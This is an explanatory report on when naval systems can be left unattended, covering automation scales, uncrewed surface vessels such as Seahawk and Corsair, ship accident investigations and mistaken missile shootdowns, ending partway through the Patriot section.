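# When to leave naval systems unattended: automation, human supervision and checks in uncrewed fleets

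## What does it mean to leave a vessel unattended?

An uncrewed surface vessel (USV) is a boat or ship that operates with no one aboard, controlled remotely, by its own software, or both. Smaller USVs, such as the 24-foot Corsair that the Texas company Saronic builds for the US Navy, are the size of a speedboat. Larger ones are ships, such as Seahawk, a trimaran about 41 metres long that the American contractor Leidos delivered to the same navy in 2021. Navies use USVs for surveillance, mine-hunting, submarine-hunting and attack. Countries other than the United States also have them. *US blows up Iranian drone in struggle against magnetic mines* (Fletcher, 2026) reported that a US warplane destroyed an Iranian USV in the Strait of Hormuz on 29 November 2026.

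A system is unattended when it runs with no one assigned to watch it at that moment, whether aboard or remotely. An uncrewed vessel is therefore still attended if someone is assigned to watch it remotely, and a vessel can be unattended even with a crew aboard.

### Four conditions that come apart

A ship can have no crew aboard, be controlled remotely, act automatically or have nobody watching it, and talk of "drone ships" tends to treat these four conditions as one. Suppose a tug tows Seahawk out of harbour with Seahawk's engines and software off. No one is aboard, no one steers it remotely and no software acts, but the tug's crew watch it the whole way, so it is attended. The next day technicians ride along while an operator on a nearby destroyer works the rudder and throttles by radio, so the ship is remotely controlled with people aboard. On the third day the technicians switch on the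 navigation software and watch the screens while it avoids traffic, so the ship is acting automatically but is both crewed and attended. That evening they anchor, switch the software off and all go to sleep without setting a watch, which leaves the ship unattended with people aboard, no remote operator and no automation running.

Seahawk's voyages mix these conditions. USNI News' *RIMPAC 2022* (2022) reports that during the Rim of the Pacific exercise (RIMPAC) that year, a detachment aboard the destroyer USS Fitzgerald controlled Seahawk, so the vessel had close human attention with nobody aboard. A photograph in Plummer's *Theodore Roosevelt Carrier Strike Group Trains with Unmanned Surface Vessel* (2026) shows a Navy robotics specialist operating Seahawk through a "local teleoperated control system". On other passages, the software steers. Berliner Zeitung's *Seahawk* describes a ship that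 plots its own route, detects obstacles and avoids other vessels. People can monitor it and intervene from a distance, but they may not be doing so.

The Navy's newest test also leaves open whether anyone was watching the vessel. Before the Navy ordered 30 medium USVs in September 2026, it required candidates to run for roughly 26 hours and more than 360 nautical miles on a single input from a control station, according to The Vanguard USA's *Navy to buy 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels for $1.2B*. The input count measures how often a person had to act, so it would be the same if an operator had watched the screen for all 26 hours without intervening. The test is therefore evidence about the navigation software, but little evidence about whether the vessel can be left alone. Engineers call that operator's job supervisory control, in which a person sets the goals, monitors a machine that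 acts by itself, and intervenes when needed. A place away from the vessel where a person does this job is called a remote operations centre (ROC).

### One ship, several degrees of automation

The degree of automation is how much of a given task the machine does, from offering information to acting without human approval, so it can vary from task to task on the same vessel. A vessel's work divides roughly into machinery, navigation, mission equipment and weapons, and Seahawk is automated to a different degree in each.

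Seahawk's autonomy varies by function. Its machinery is the most ambitious part. A Leidos vice president said that every mechanical and electrical system aboard was designed to run for months without maintenance or a crew, according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time*. This is the builder's description of the design, not a record of months actually run. Navigation is automated, but people can override it. In 2022, Seahawk towed a sonar array whose data went back to sailors on crewed ships. It had no weapons at delivery, so nobody had to decide how far to automate them.

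A vessel could hardly have a single level of control, because tasks differ in how fast they go wrong, how much harm a mistake does and whether anyone can undo it. A cooling pump that trips at night may leave an hour to respond. A ship crossing ahead leaves minutes, and a missile launch may be impossible to undo. A level strict enough for the missile would give the pump more human supervision than it needs. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) notes that the British industry code for small autonomous craft allows different levels of control for different functions on the same vessel.

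Cutting the crew can also change a task's level of automation without anyone choosing the new level. Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, imagine a team leader with several operators, each controlling one subtask with some help from a machine. A designer automates two of those jobs and gives both to one person, who no longer controls anything and only stands by in case the automation fails. On the six-level scale that the car industry uses, this is level 3. Frizell and Weir advise designers to avoid it because automation tends to fail quickly and in the hardest situations, just when the monitor knows least about what has been going on. For warships they extend the warning to level 4, where the automation runs alone in certain conditions and then hands over, because battle damage can force a handover without the warning a car can give before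 leaving the motorway.

Their case rests on an analogy with driving and a hypothetical team, and they offer no measurements from ships. But they are right that the labels can mislead designers, who may believe they have automated a whole task when they have only defined it too narrowly. For example, an engine that starts, runs and stops by itself still needs somebody to change a clogged filter.

### The scales

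The best-known scale comes from a 1978 report on undersea teleoperators (remotely controlled underwater robots), in which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set out ten levels. Later writers have reworded them many times. The version below follows the American Bureau of Shipping, a classification society that sets and certifies technical standards for ships, as reprinted by the National Academies. The numbering and the right-hand column are added here.

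| Level | What the computer does | Where the person stands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Decides and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Decides and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Decides and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | On the loop |
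| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | On the loop, if there is still time to stop it |
| 8 | Informs the person only when asked | Outside the loop |
| 9 | Informs the person only when its own program calls for it | Outside the loop |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Outside the loop |

A person is in the loop when the machine waits for approval, and on the loop when the machine acts unless the person stops it. The division falls between levels 5 and 6, so if the operator is distracted, the action waits at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. The American Bureau of Shipping nonetheless classes levels 6 and 7 as "human in the loop", so a contract or policy that uses the phrase should also state what happens when the operator does nothing.

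A person in or on the loop can still make poor judgements. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss problems it fails to report. Psychologists have produced it repeatedly in simulator experiments. Mode confusion is a false belief about which control mode a system is in, as when an officer thinks the autopilot is following the planned track when it is only holding a heading.

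Another weakness of a single ladder is that it assigns one level of automation to a whole task. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed splitting a task into four stages, each with its own degree of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. In collision avoidance, for example, radar and cameras detect another ship, software calculates how close it will pass, a person or a program chooses a turn, and the rudder moves. A navy could automate the first two stages completely and leave the third to an officer.

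Bureau Veritas, another classification society, built its 2019 guidelines on nearly the same four columns. In the lowest degree, A0, the system gathers information and people do the rest. In A1 the system also analyses the information. In A2 it also initiates actions, but a person keeps the authority to decide. In both A3 and A4 the system does everything. The only difference is that an A3 system always informs a person of its decisions and actions, while an A4 system does so only in an emergency. That difference matters a good deal for unattended running, because A3's messages are useful only if someone is assigned to read them.

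The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations body that regulates shipping, took a coarser approach. For the scoping exercise it began in 2018, a review of which existing rules could apply to autonomous ships, it used four degrees:

1. A ship with automated processes and decision support, with seafarers aboard to operate and control it.
2. A remotely controlled ship with seafarers aboard.
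3. A remotely controlled ship without seafarers aboard.
4. A fully autonomous ship, whose operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

These degrees worked for sorting regulations, but they are less useful for deciding what to leave unattended, because they mix where the crew is with who or what is in control. Degrees two and three differ only in whether seafarers are aboard. Degree four concerns who or what makes decisions, and leaves open whether anyone is aboard. None of the degrees depends on whether a person is watching. The Norwegian Forum for Autonomous Ships partly avoided this confusion by using a grid, with bridge staffing on one axis and degree of autonomy on the other. In May 2026, the IMO adopted a fuller safety code, the MASS Code, which is not yet mandatory.

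### Why navies want fewer people on watch

In most accounts, danger is the first reason for reducing or removing the crew. Warships draw fire, and Frizell and Weir treat a smaller crew as a goal in its own right because it exposes fewer people. They add that lower cost may or may not be a main driver. Commanders can also take risks with an empty boat that they would not take with a crewed one.

The price gap is still large. The 30 medium USVs cost about $40 million each on average, while Anadolu's *US sea drones enter combat* puts conventional warships at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. This comparison somewhat overstates the drone's advantage, because a destroyer does far more and the price of an empty hull leaves out the operators and maintainers who stay ashore or on another ship. But a navy can buy more of the cheaper hulls, and having more ships is tactically useful. The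 officer who ran the USVs at RIMPAC in 2022 described a group of four ships of which only one has a crew, so that an enemy has to work out which ship is doing what.

A vessel without a crew also needs no food, bunks or sleep, so it can stay at sea for as long as its fuel and machinery last. Fuel is still a constraint. Naval News' *U.S. Navy drills in at-sea USV fueling ahead of CSG deployment* (2026) reports that Seahawk had to practise taking fuel from an oiler off Southern California before it could deploy with a carrier, and that the captain in charge of the programme said it "can't be an anchor" for the ships around it.

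Jamming is another reason to run vessels unattended, and it calls for more software, not simply fewer sailors. Remote control needs a link, and an enemy will try to cut it. ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities* reports Leidos's claim that Seahawk can switch to alternate communications paths and has reached its waypoints in tests without GPS. Saronic tested eight Corsairs together more than 70 nautical miles offshore, partly with communications denied, according to gCaptain's *Billion-Dollar USV Builder Saronic Scores Operational Milestone in Oman Rescue*. Both are makers' accounts of their own trials. A vessel that has lost every link is in practice unattended, even if someone ashore is assigned to watch it, so a navy that expects jamming has to plan for unattended running even if it would prefer to avoid it.

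### What is at sea

Captain Garrett Miller, who commands the US Navy's surface development group, told a symposium in January 2026 that the Navy went from four small USVs to hundreds within 2025 (reported by Fletcher). Most of the medium USVs are still to come. Galliano Marine Services, Huntington Ingalls Industries and Saronic will build ten each, and the Navy expects the first before the end of its 2027 fiscal year, according to Military Times' *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M* (2026).

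Other navies are at very different stages. Ukraine, with little left of its conventional fleet, used cheap USVs to push Russia's Black Sea Fleet onto the defensive. Australia and Britain recently joined the United States in testing more than 40 autonomous and crewed systems off Southern California. Shephard Media's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* reports that two companies in Britain have proposed an uncrewed submarine-hunter, but that the Royal Navy has set neither a requirement nor a timeline for one. The article also reports a caution from Admiral Daryl Caudle, the US chief of naval operations, that what uncrewed systems have done on land in Ukraine is hard to repeat across 5,000 nautical miles of Pacific.

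Seahawk is now attempting a similar crossing. On 14 October 2026, the acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, announced that the strike group of the carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt had become the first to deploy with a large USV. The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026) reports that the group left San Diego in late September, while The Maritime Executive reports that the carrier left on 8 October.

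The smaller craft had already seen combat in the war with Iran. Military Times' *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* (2026) reports that three Corsairs struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility at the Bandar Abbas naval base in July, which US Central Command called the first American use of sea drones in combat. A month earlier, a Corsair had picked up two soldiers whose Apache helicopter had come down off Oman and carried them to where another helicopter could hoist them aboard, according to MarineLink's *US Navy Drone Rescues Apache Helicopter Crew* (2026). Both missions were uncrewed, but that doesn't establish how much a person steered the boats. Central Command's published statements are mostly about the boats and the results, though it did name Task Force 59 as the boat's operator in the rescue.

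Mine clearance in the Strait of Hormuz is the clearest example of tasks divided within one mission, although officials have described it differently. *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran's Mines From Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, who in August credited divers, SEALs and air power with clearing the shipping lanes and did not mention drones. In October Cao said that the work would have been impossible without underwater drones. *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen N R, 2026) cites a Financial Times account, from unnamed people familiar with the mission, that describes roles for both divers and drones. Uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles searched the seabed with sonar. When they found a suspected mine, divers could swim up to it and attach a charge, or a robotic craft could destroy it.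 Machines took over much of the searching, but people still went into the water beside live mines. This arrangement is usually called human-machine teaming, in which people and automated systems divide the tasks, information and authority needed for one goal.

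## What do ship accidents show about automated steering and navigation?

Uncrewed vessels have sailed too little to show much about how automated steering goes wrong. Most of the evidence comes from crewed ships, where investigators could question the people on the bridge and study the recorded data. The four cases here are a cruise ship, two American warships and a New Zealand survey vessel. All four had people on watch, so the accidents also provide evidence of how much a watch helps when most of the work is automated.

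### Royal Majesty: a loose cable

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. The fullest account of the voyage is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The autopilot steered along a track that the navigator had programmed, using GPS positions to correct for wind and current. About 52 minutes out, the antenna cable came away from its connector and the GPS receiver lost the satellite signals. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates where a ship is from its last known position, speed and heading. That estimate did not account for sideways drift, and for the next 33 hours an east-northeasterly wind and sea pushed the ship west of its track. At 22:25 on 10 June the ship ran onto a shoal east of Nantucket, about 17 nautical miles from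 where the officers thought they were. No one was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The receiver signalled the change with a one-second chirp and the letters "DR" and "SOL" on a screen three inches high. The screen was in the chart room, behind the console where the officers worked. The receiver also had a switch for a loud external alarm, but the installer had never connected it.

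The autopilot should have detected the problem as well. Raytheon's receiver marked its positions as invalid in the data it sent. STN Atlas, the German company that built the autopilot, had assumed that a GPS receiver that lost its satellite signal would send blank fields, stop transmitting or repeat the same position, so the autopilot's software did not check the marker. Both companies were working to the same industry standard, which had no code for dead reckoning from this kind of receiver.

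Another alarm could have warned the crew before the ship reached the shoal. The autopilot kept its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded a loud alarm if the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 metres. This check normally compared two independent sources. Once the cable was loose, the GPS position was also dead reckoning, based on the same gyrocompass and speed log as the autopilot's estimate. The two positions therefore matched, and the alarm did not sound while the ship drifted away from both.

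The officers took the silence to mean that the GPS was working. When it had dropped out before, the alarm had usually sounded and the radar map had jumped about. The captain required them to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they copied the positions from the GPS, so the chart repeated the error. The ship also had a working Loran-C receiver, which fixes a position from radio stations on land, and comparing it with the GPS would have exposed the error. The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to reconcile with an error of some 17 miles a few hours later, and the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking.

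The crew had other chances to catch the error that evening. The depth alarm was still at zero, its harbour setting; at the usual three metres it might have given 40 minutes' warning. The chief officer identified a radar echo as the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, but it probably came from a different buoy about 15 miles away. The second officer, who relieved him, never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had. Lookouts then reported high red lights, which were on radio towers on Nantucket, and later blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged these reports but trusted the map display and did nothing.

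After the accident, STN Atlas updated its software to a newer version of the standard and took steps to exclude receivers capable of dead reckoning from its systems. The NTSB recommended alarms that continue until someone silences them, automatic comparison of positions from independent receivers, and formal training for bridge officers. It also called for failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers work out what would happen if each part of a system failed. Analyzing the antenna cable this way would probably have exposed the fault before the ship sailed.

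### USS Yorktown: a zero in a database

In 1997 the US Navy was using the cruiser USS Yorktown to test "Smart Ship" automation, meant to let a smaller crew run the ship. On 21 September, off Cape Charles, Virginia, a crew member entered a zero in a database field. A program tried to divide by it, the error crashed computers across the ship's network, and the propulsion system stopped.

The public account comes mostly from the trade press, so it is much thinner than the record for Royal Majesty. Government Computer News reported in July 1998 that the ship had needed a tow into Norfolk. Its source, Anthony DiGiorgio, a civilian engineer who worked on the fleet's control systems, blamed the Windows NT operating system. Atlantic Fleet officials said the ship had been dead in the water for about two hours and 45 minutes but denied that it was towed, and the captain said it had returned under its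 own power. DiGiorgio then complained that the magazine had altered his statements, but the magazine stood by its story.

The tow and the operating system's role remain in dispute, but both sides accepted that a computer failure had stopped the ship. Whoever entered the zero had no obvious reason to expect that a database entry could stop the engines. The software should have rejected a value it could not use, and the propulsion controls should have been able to keep running without the database. Fleet officials said the remedy was to train the people who managed the program to bypass a bad field and correct the value. Such training would shorten the next stoppage, but it relies on someone aboard knowing the procedure.

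### USS John S. McCain: steering on the wrong screen

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. According to the Navy's report, the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to hold course while also working the throttles, so he ordered another sailor to take the throttles at a neighbouring touch-screen station. The crew unknowingly transferred the steering to that station too. The helmsman found that his wheel did nothing and reported that he had lost steering.

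The rudder had been slightly to the right to hold the course. When control moved, the rudder returned to the centre and the ship began to swing left. The captain ordered a lower speed, but the controls for the two propeller shafts were not linked, and at first only the left shaft slowed. That turned the ship further left, across the tanker's path. The crew regained control about three minutes after reporting the loss, too late to avoid the tanker. NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* reports that ten sailors died and 48 were injured. The steering gear worked throughout, and the report describes the loss of steering as "perceived".

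The screens could show which station had control, so checking the neighbouring display could have revealed the error. But several sailors on watch had come on loan from a cruiser with a different steering system. Washington Examiner's *’30 seconds’* reports that the crew did not know the system well and that several watchkeepers were severely fatigued. The ship was also running in a backup mode that let one station take the steering without the other agreeing to give it up. Investigators quoted by Professional Mariner said this mode "allowed for an unintentional, unilateral transfer of steering control".

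A radio call might have helped too. The captain's standing orders required one after a steering failure, and without it the tanker's master lacked information he needed, according to the NTSB findings reprinted by PassageMaker. Investigators disagreed about how much the tanker was to blame. Singapore's transport ministry found that its crew had not done enough, according to Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*, but the NTSB concluded that the master could not reasonably have recognised the danger in time.

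NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) gives the agency's view of the cause in its title, but the agency also found that the design of the touch screens had made the crew's errors more likely. The Navy changed both the training and the equipment, announcing in August 2019 that mechanical controls would replace the touch screens on its destroyers from the following summer. With a pair of physical throttles, a sailor can push both levers together, and anyone nearby can see if one is behind the other. Levers alone do not stop control from moving to another station, so training and the choice of mode still matter.

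### HMNZS Manawanui: an autopilot left on

On 5 October 2024, HMNZS Manawanui, a diving and survey ship of the Royal New Zealand Navy, was mapping uncharted water off the south coast of Samoa's Upolu island. It steered with azimuth thrusters, propellers on pods that swivel beneath the hull. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* reconstructed what followed almost second by second from the ship's recorder, which also captured voices on the bridge.

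At 18:11 the ship turned onto a heading of 340 degrees, towards a reef, and about two minutes later it was in autopilot. At 18:14:47 the officer in charge of the ship used the thruster controls to turn right, away from land. Those controls do not steer in autopilot, so the ship held its heading. He told his supervisor there was "no steering to starboard". He then ordered the thrusters astern and raised the power, eventually to 100 percent, but the thrusters were still driving the ship ahead, so it sped up from about 6 knots to 10.7. It first struck the reef at 18:17:59, just over three minutes after the failed turn.

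Nearly ten minutes later, someone on the bridge asked whether to take the ship out of autopilot. The crew did so and regained control of the thrusters, but the ship was already stuck. All 75 people got off. The ship caught fire, capsized and sank.

The officers should have caught the error by using a card on the bridge. They thought that thruster control had failed, and the card for that failure starts with switching from autopilot to manual, so the correct drill would have worked even though their diagnosis was wrong. Other defences were missing too. No one had loaded a navigation plan for the survey into the chart system, and no one on the recording remarked on the chart alarm that began at 18:15:20. Neither the captain nor the supervisor held the endorsement required for that ship. The officer in charge held one, but the Court decided that he had not been eligible because he had not completed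 the required courses.

The recorder's evidence was incomplete. The Court inferred when the autopilot was on from the thrusters' movements, since in autopilot one thruster stays aligned with the hull while the other makes the corrections. Technicians recovered the chart system's hard drives but could not extract usable data in time. Even so, the Court found no evidence of a power or steering failure, and it is hard to see why switching off the autopilot would have restored control if the thrusters had been broken.

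The navy paused survey work during the inquiry. The Court's recommendations fall under eight headings, including risk management, training, operating instructions and lifesaving equipment. None proposes changing the thruster controls or how they show that the autopilot is on.

### Did the automation fail?

Yorktown is the clearest case of automation failing, because its software could not handle an ordinary typing mistake. On Royal Majesty, a connector broke and the automation handled the break badly. The receiver and the autopilot each worked as designed, but they were poorly integrated. Nothing in the steering broke on John S. McCain or Manawanui. Both crews mistook a control setting for a mechanical fault, an error known as mode confusion.

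But blaming those two accidents on human error alone would be premature, because equipment can work as designed and still be poorly designed. On Manawanui, an officer could demand a hard turn and then full power astern while the autopilot stayed on, whereas a car's cruise control switches off when the driver brakes. If a ship's autopilot switched off in the same way, someone who brushed a lever could disengage it without noticing. A designer could reduce that risk by requiring a firm movement and adding an alarm that continues until someone acknowledges it.

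How people label an accident affects what they try to fix. NZ Herald called human error and the failure to disengage the autopilot the "root cause" of the loss of HMNZS Manawanui. The Court of Inquiry had considered a root-cause analysis but rejected it because it might narrow attention to one or two causes when many had interacted. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025) lists twelve contributing factors besides the direct causes. The Court's approach is more useful to a navy planning uncrewed ships. Taking the officer off the ship removes one person who can make the mistake, but poor instructions and missing qualifications can persist in a remote operations centre ashore.

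The Royal Majesty accident also raises the question of who or what should check automated navigation. STN Atlas's manual had warned that a navigator might lose interest in "overseeing a faultlessly functioning system", and suggested automating the supervision as the next stage of development. The NTSB agreed that people monitor automation poorly, but insisted that a human must keep primary responsibility for navigation. Its technical recommendations still moved some way towards the manufacturer's idea, since a computer that compared GPS with Loran-C would probably have caught the error long before the officers did. However, the ship already had an automatic check, the 200-metre alarm, which failed because both positions it compared came from the same instruments. An uncrewed vessel has no lookout to notice unexpected lights, so it needs at least one check that does not share inputs with the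 system it is checking.

### Is human steering any safer?

Defenders of automation can point out that people ran ships aground long before autopilots. In September 1923, seven US Navy destroyers struck the rocks at Honda Point, California, at about 20 knots, and 23 sailors died. Their leader was navigating by dead reckoning and discounted a radio bearing that put the ships further north. The officers of the Royal Majesty made a similar mistake, but they relied on a map display instead of an officer's calculation.

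A passenger vessel ran aground in Alaska in 2007 after its master had left an inexperienced third mate on watch unsupervised, according to Marine Link's *Report on 2007 Passenger Cessel Grounding* (2009). Accidents like this are part of the reason for automating. The Norwegian classification society DNV began working on bridge design in the early 1970s because human error caused so many groundings and collisions.

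The reply refutes the argument that automation is unsafe because automated ships have accidents, but it does not show that automation is safer. A study of 100 marine casualties, cited by the NTSB, contains evidence for both sides. Poor knowledge of equipment contributed to 35 percent of the casualties and poor design for human use to a third, which seems to count against putting more equipment on the bridge. But the most common problem was that crews misused radar or did not use it at all, and in some of those cases relying more on the equipment might have helped.

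### Why accident lists cannot give a rate

Comparing automated with manual steering requires the number of accidents under each, divided by the hours ships spent under each. An accident list gives only the number of accidents, so the same list can fit opposite conclusions. Suppose a list shows 10 groundings under autopilot and 30 under manual steering. If the ships spent nine million hours on autopilot and one million under manual steering, the rates are about 1 and 30 per million hours, and autopilot looks far safer. If the hours were reversed, the rates would be 10 and about 3, and manual steering would look safer.

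In June 1995, thirteen days after Royal Majesty ran aground on autopilot, the cruise ship Star Princess struck a submerged rock in Alaska under the direction of a local pilot, according to NTSB's *Grounding of the Liberian Passenger Ship Star Princess on Poundstone Rock*. One accident of each kind does not show which way of steering is riskier. The published figures are not enough to calculate an accident rate even for Royal Majesty's system, because the maker reported that about 200 units were in service but not how many hours they had spent steering.

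Comparing accidents per hour under autopilot and manual steering would still not be fair, because crews tend to use autopilot on the open sea and steer by hand in harbours and narrow channels, where there are more hazards. Manual steering could therefore have a higher accident rate even if it were safer in any given stretch of water. Ships with newer equipment may also differ from others in age, crew training and maintenance.

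Averted accidents leave an even larger gap in the evidence. Royal Majesty's officers had dealt with GPS dropouts many times by switching the autopilot to another mode until the signal returned. People caught those failures of automation, which became public only because the ship later ran aground. Autopilots also hold a safe course while a tired officer's attention wanders, but the ship then reaches port with no accident to investigate. Without counts of both kinds of event, nobody can say which happens more often. The same gap affects the evidence from collisions in trials of uncrewed boats.

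Anyone compiling a list of automation accidents also has to decide what counts as one. The John S. McCain collision would be classed under training and oversight based on the NTSB's statement of cause, but under design based on its finding on the touch screens. The four ships compared here were chosen because automation played a part in their accidents, so they cannot show how often automation contributes to accidents in general.

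A detailed investigation can establish that a particular failure is possible. A single grounding showed that two position sources could agree and both be wrong, and an engineer can look for the same weakness in a USV without knowing how common it is.

Measuring how often a system fails requires running it for a long time and keeping good records, including every time a person had to step in. If failures occur at random and at a steady rate, a run of *n* hours without one shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. The Navy's recent test for medium USVs lasted roughly 26 hours, and even a faultless run of that length would be compatible with a failure about every nine hours. To show with the same confidence that failures happen less than once in 10,000 hours, a fleet would need about 30,000 hours without any. Thirty boats running continuously could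 reach that total in six weeks, but the result would hold only for the kinds of weather and traffic they had met.

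## What do mistaken shootdowns show about automated weapons?

A navy can run navigation software for thousands of hours and count the failures, but crews rarely fire air-defence missiles outside exercises. Most of what people know about mistaken shootdowns comes from a few investigations. The main ones concern an airliner that the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, two coalition jets that US Army Patriot batteries shot down during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and a US fighter that the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down in 2024.

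Both cruisers used Aegis, a combat system that connects a ship's radar, computers and missiles. Patriot does a similar job on land. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by ARI, an American group that campaigns on AI policy, lists Aegis, Patriot and the Navy's Phalanx gun among weapons that can select and engage targets without a human under defined conditions. But a crew can leave those functions off, and people took part in most of these decisions to fire.

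### USS Vincennes: a climbing airliner reported as descending

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. About seven minutes later, two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1988), the report of the inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compares the crew's testimony with a second-by-second record from the ship's computers.

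The first false information was about the aircraft's identity. Aircraft answer radio interrogations with coded signals, and Flight 655 sent a code of the kind civil aircraft use. But about three minutes after take-off, the sailor responsible for identifying aircraft saw a different code, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. His equipment picked up replies only from a distance that he set by hand, and he had left it set on Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. The code may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground there, because the weather was carrying signals unusually far. The sailor announced that the aircraft was an F-14. One officer later called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the aircraft remained labelled as an F-14.

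The crew also got the altitude wrong. Aegis recorded the aircraft climbing until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. Shortly before Rogers decided to fire, a petty officer began reporting over the internal voice circuit that it was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed this on without checking the console in front of him. He testified that he "had no reason to doubt" the sailors making the reports. The large screens Rogers watched could not show altitude in real time.

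Navy medical specialists suggested that the petty officer, already convinced he was tracking an F-14, had unconsciously made the data fit an attack. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have swapped the figures for range and altitude, or read out ranges that others took for altitudes. Range falls steadily as an aircraft approaches, so either mistake would have made the aircraft sound as if it were descending.

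Vincennes had broadcast warnings, and its crew treated the lack of a reply as evidence that the aircraft was hostile. But some of the warnings went out on the military distress frequency, and the wording did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling. Fogarty thought the airliner's pilot was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to monitor the civil distress frequency.

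Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat, and he spent much of that time on the gunboats. He had his superiors' agreement to fire at 20 miles but let the aircraft come closer. He turned the firing key at 06:54:05 UTC. Several other people had to act before a missile could launch. One operator pressed the guidance-beam request button more than 20 times while an inexperienced officer struggled to complete the authorisation. These steps controlled who could launch but did not prompt anyone to recheck the aircraft's identity.

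Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. This is the best evidence for trusting the machine more, but Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft, as Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out when he endorsed the report. The crew first labelled the flight "unknown assumed enemy" because standing orders required that label for every aircraft coming from Iran. The correct data would still have shown an unidentified aircraft flying towards the ship and ignoring warnings. A program instructed to fire on any such aircraft would have fired too, unless its instructions also took account of the climb.

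The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because even at 13,000 feet the aircraft was low enough to attack within the next nine miles. He still recommended redesigning the displays to separate crucial information from the rest.

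The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft and judged it no threat. His reasons included its course relative to his ship, the absence of radar emissions and the F-14's limited capability against ships. His judgement was easier because the aircraft was not flying towards him, but it shows that a crew could read the available information differently.

The Pentagon cleared Captain Rogers and his crew but faulted one officer for not adequately verifying what he told Rogers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. In a memorandum on the U.S. Department of Defense report, the defence secretary directed Central Command to withdraw an administrative censure.

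### Patriot in Iraq: jets classified as missiles

A Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado early on 23 March 2003, as the plane returned to its base in Kuwait. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, according to The Register (2004). The Tornado's two crew and the American pilot died. In a third incident, Patriot equipment mistakenly tracked another US fighter. Its pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and attacked its radar.

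In the Patriot shootdowns, the false information came from the software. It classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Register reports that the defence ministry also blamed a failure of the Tornado's identification system, and said the US troops were inexperienced, relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft.

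Patriot can fire automatically, or it can propose a target and wait for a person to approve it. The Army preferred the automatic mode. But *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) found that in some of the incidents, which it does not identify, the system was in its semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. In those cases human approval was not an independent check, because the approver accepted the classification that needed checking.

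Patriot's display probably made its errors harder to catch. MIT Technology Review describes a control station where the system's classifications appeared as icons on a screen. A missile icon shows an operator how the computer has classified an object, but not how close it came to choosing a different classification. To catch an error, the crew needed other evidence, such as a radio call to the pilot or a track from another radar. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports on an Army briefing that called for better ways for air-defence controllers to talk directly to aircraft.

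According to the same briefing, Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had declined. Such training is dangerous preparation for a campaign with many friendly jets in the sky. If a radar detects 10 enemy missiles and 10,000 friendly flights, and its software recognises every missile but mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, half of its 20 missile alarms will be false. An operator who trained on exercises where nearly every alarm was real will expect far fewer mistakes.

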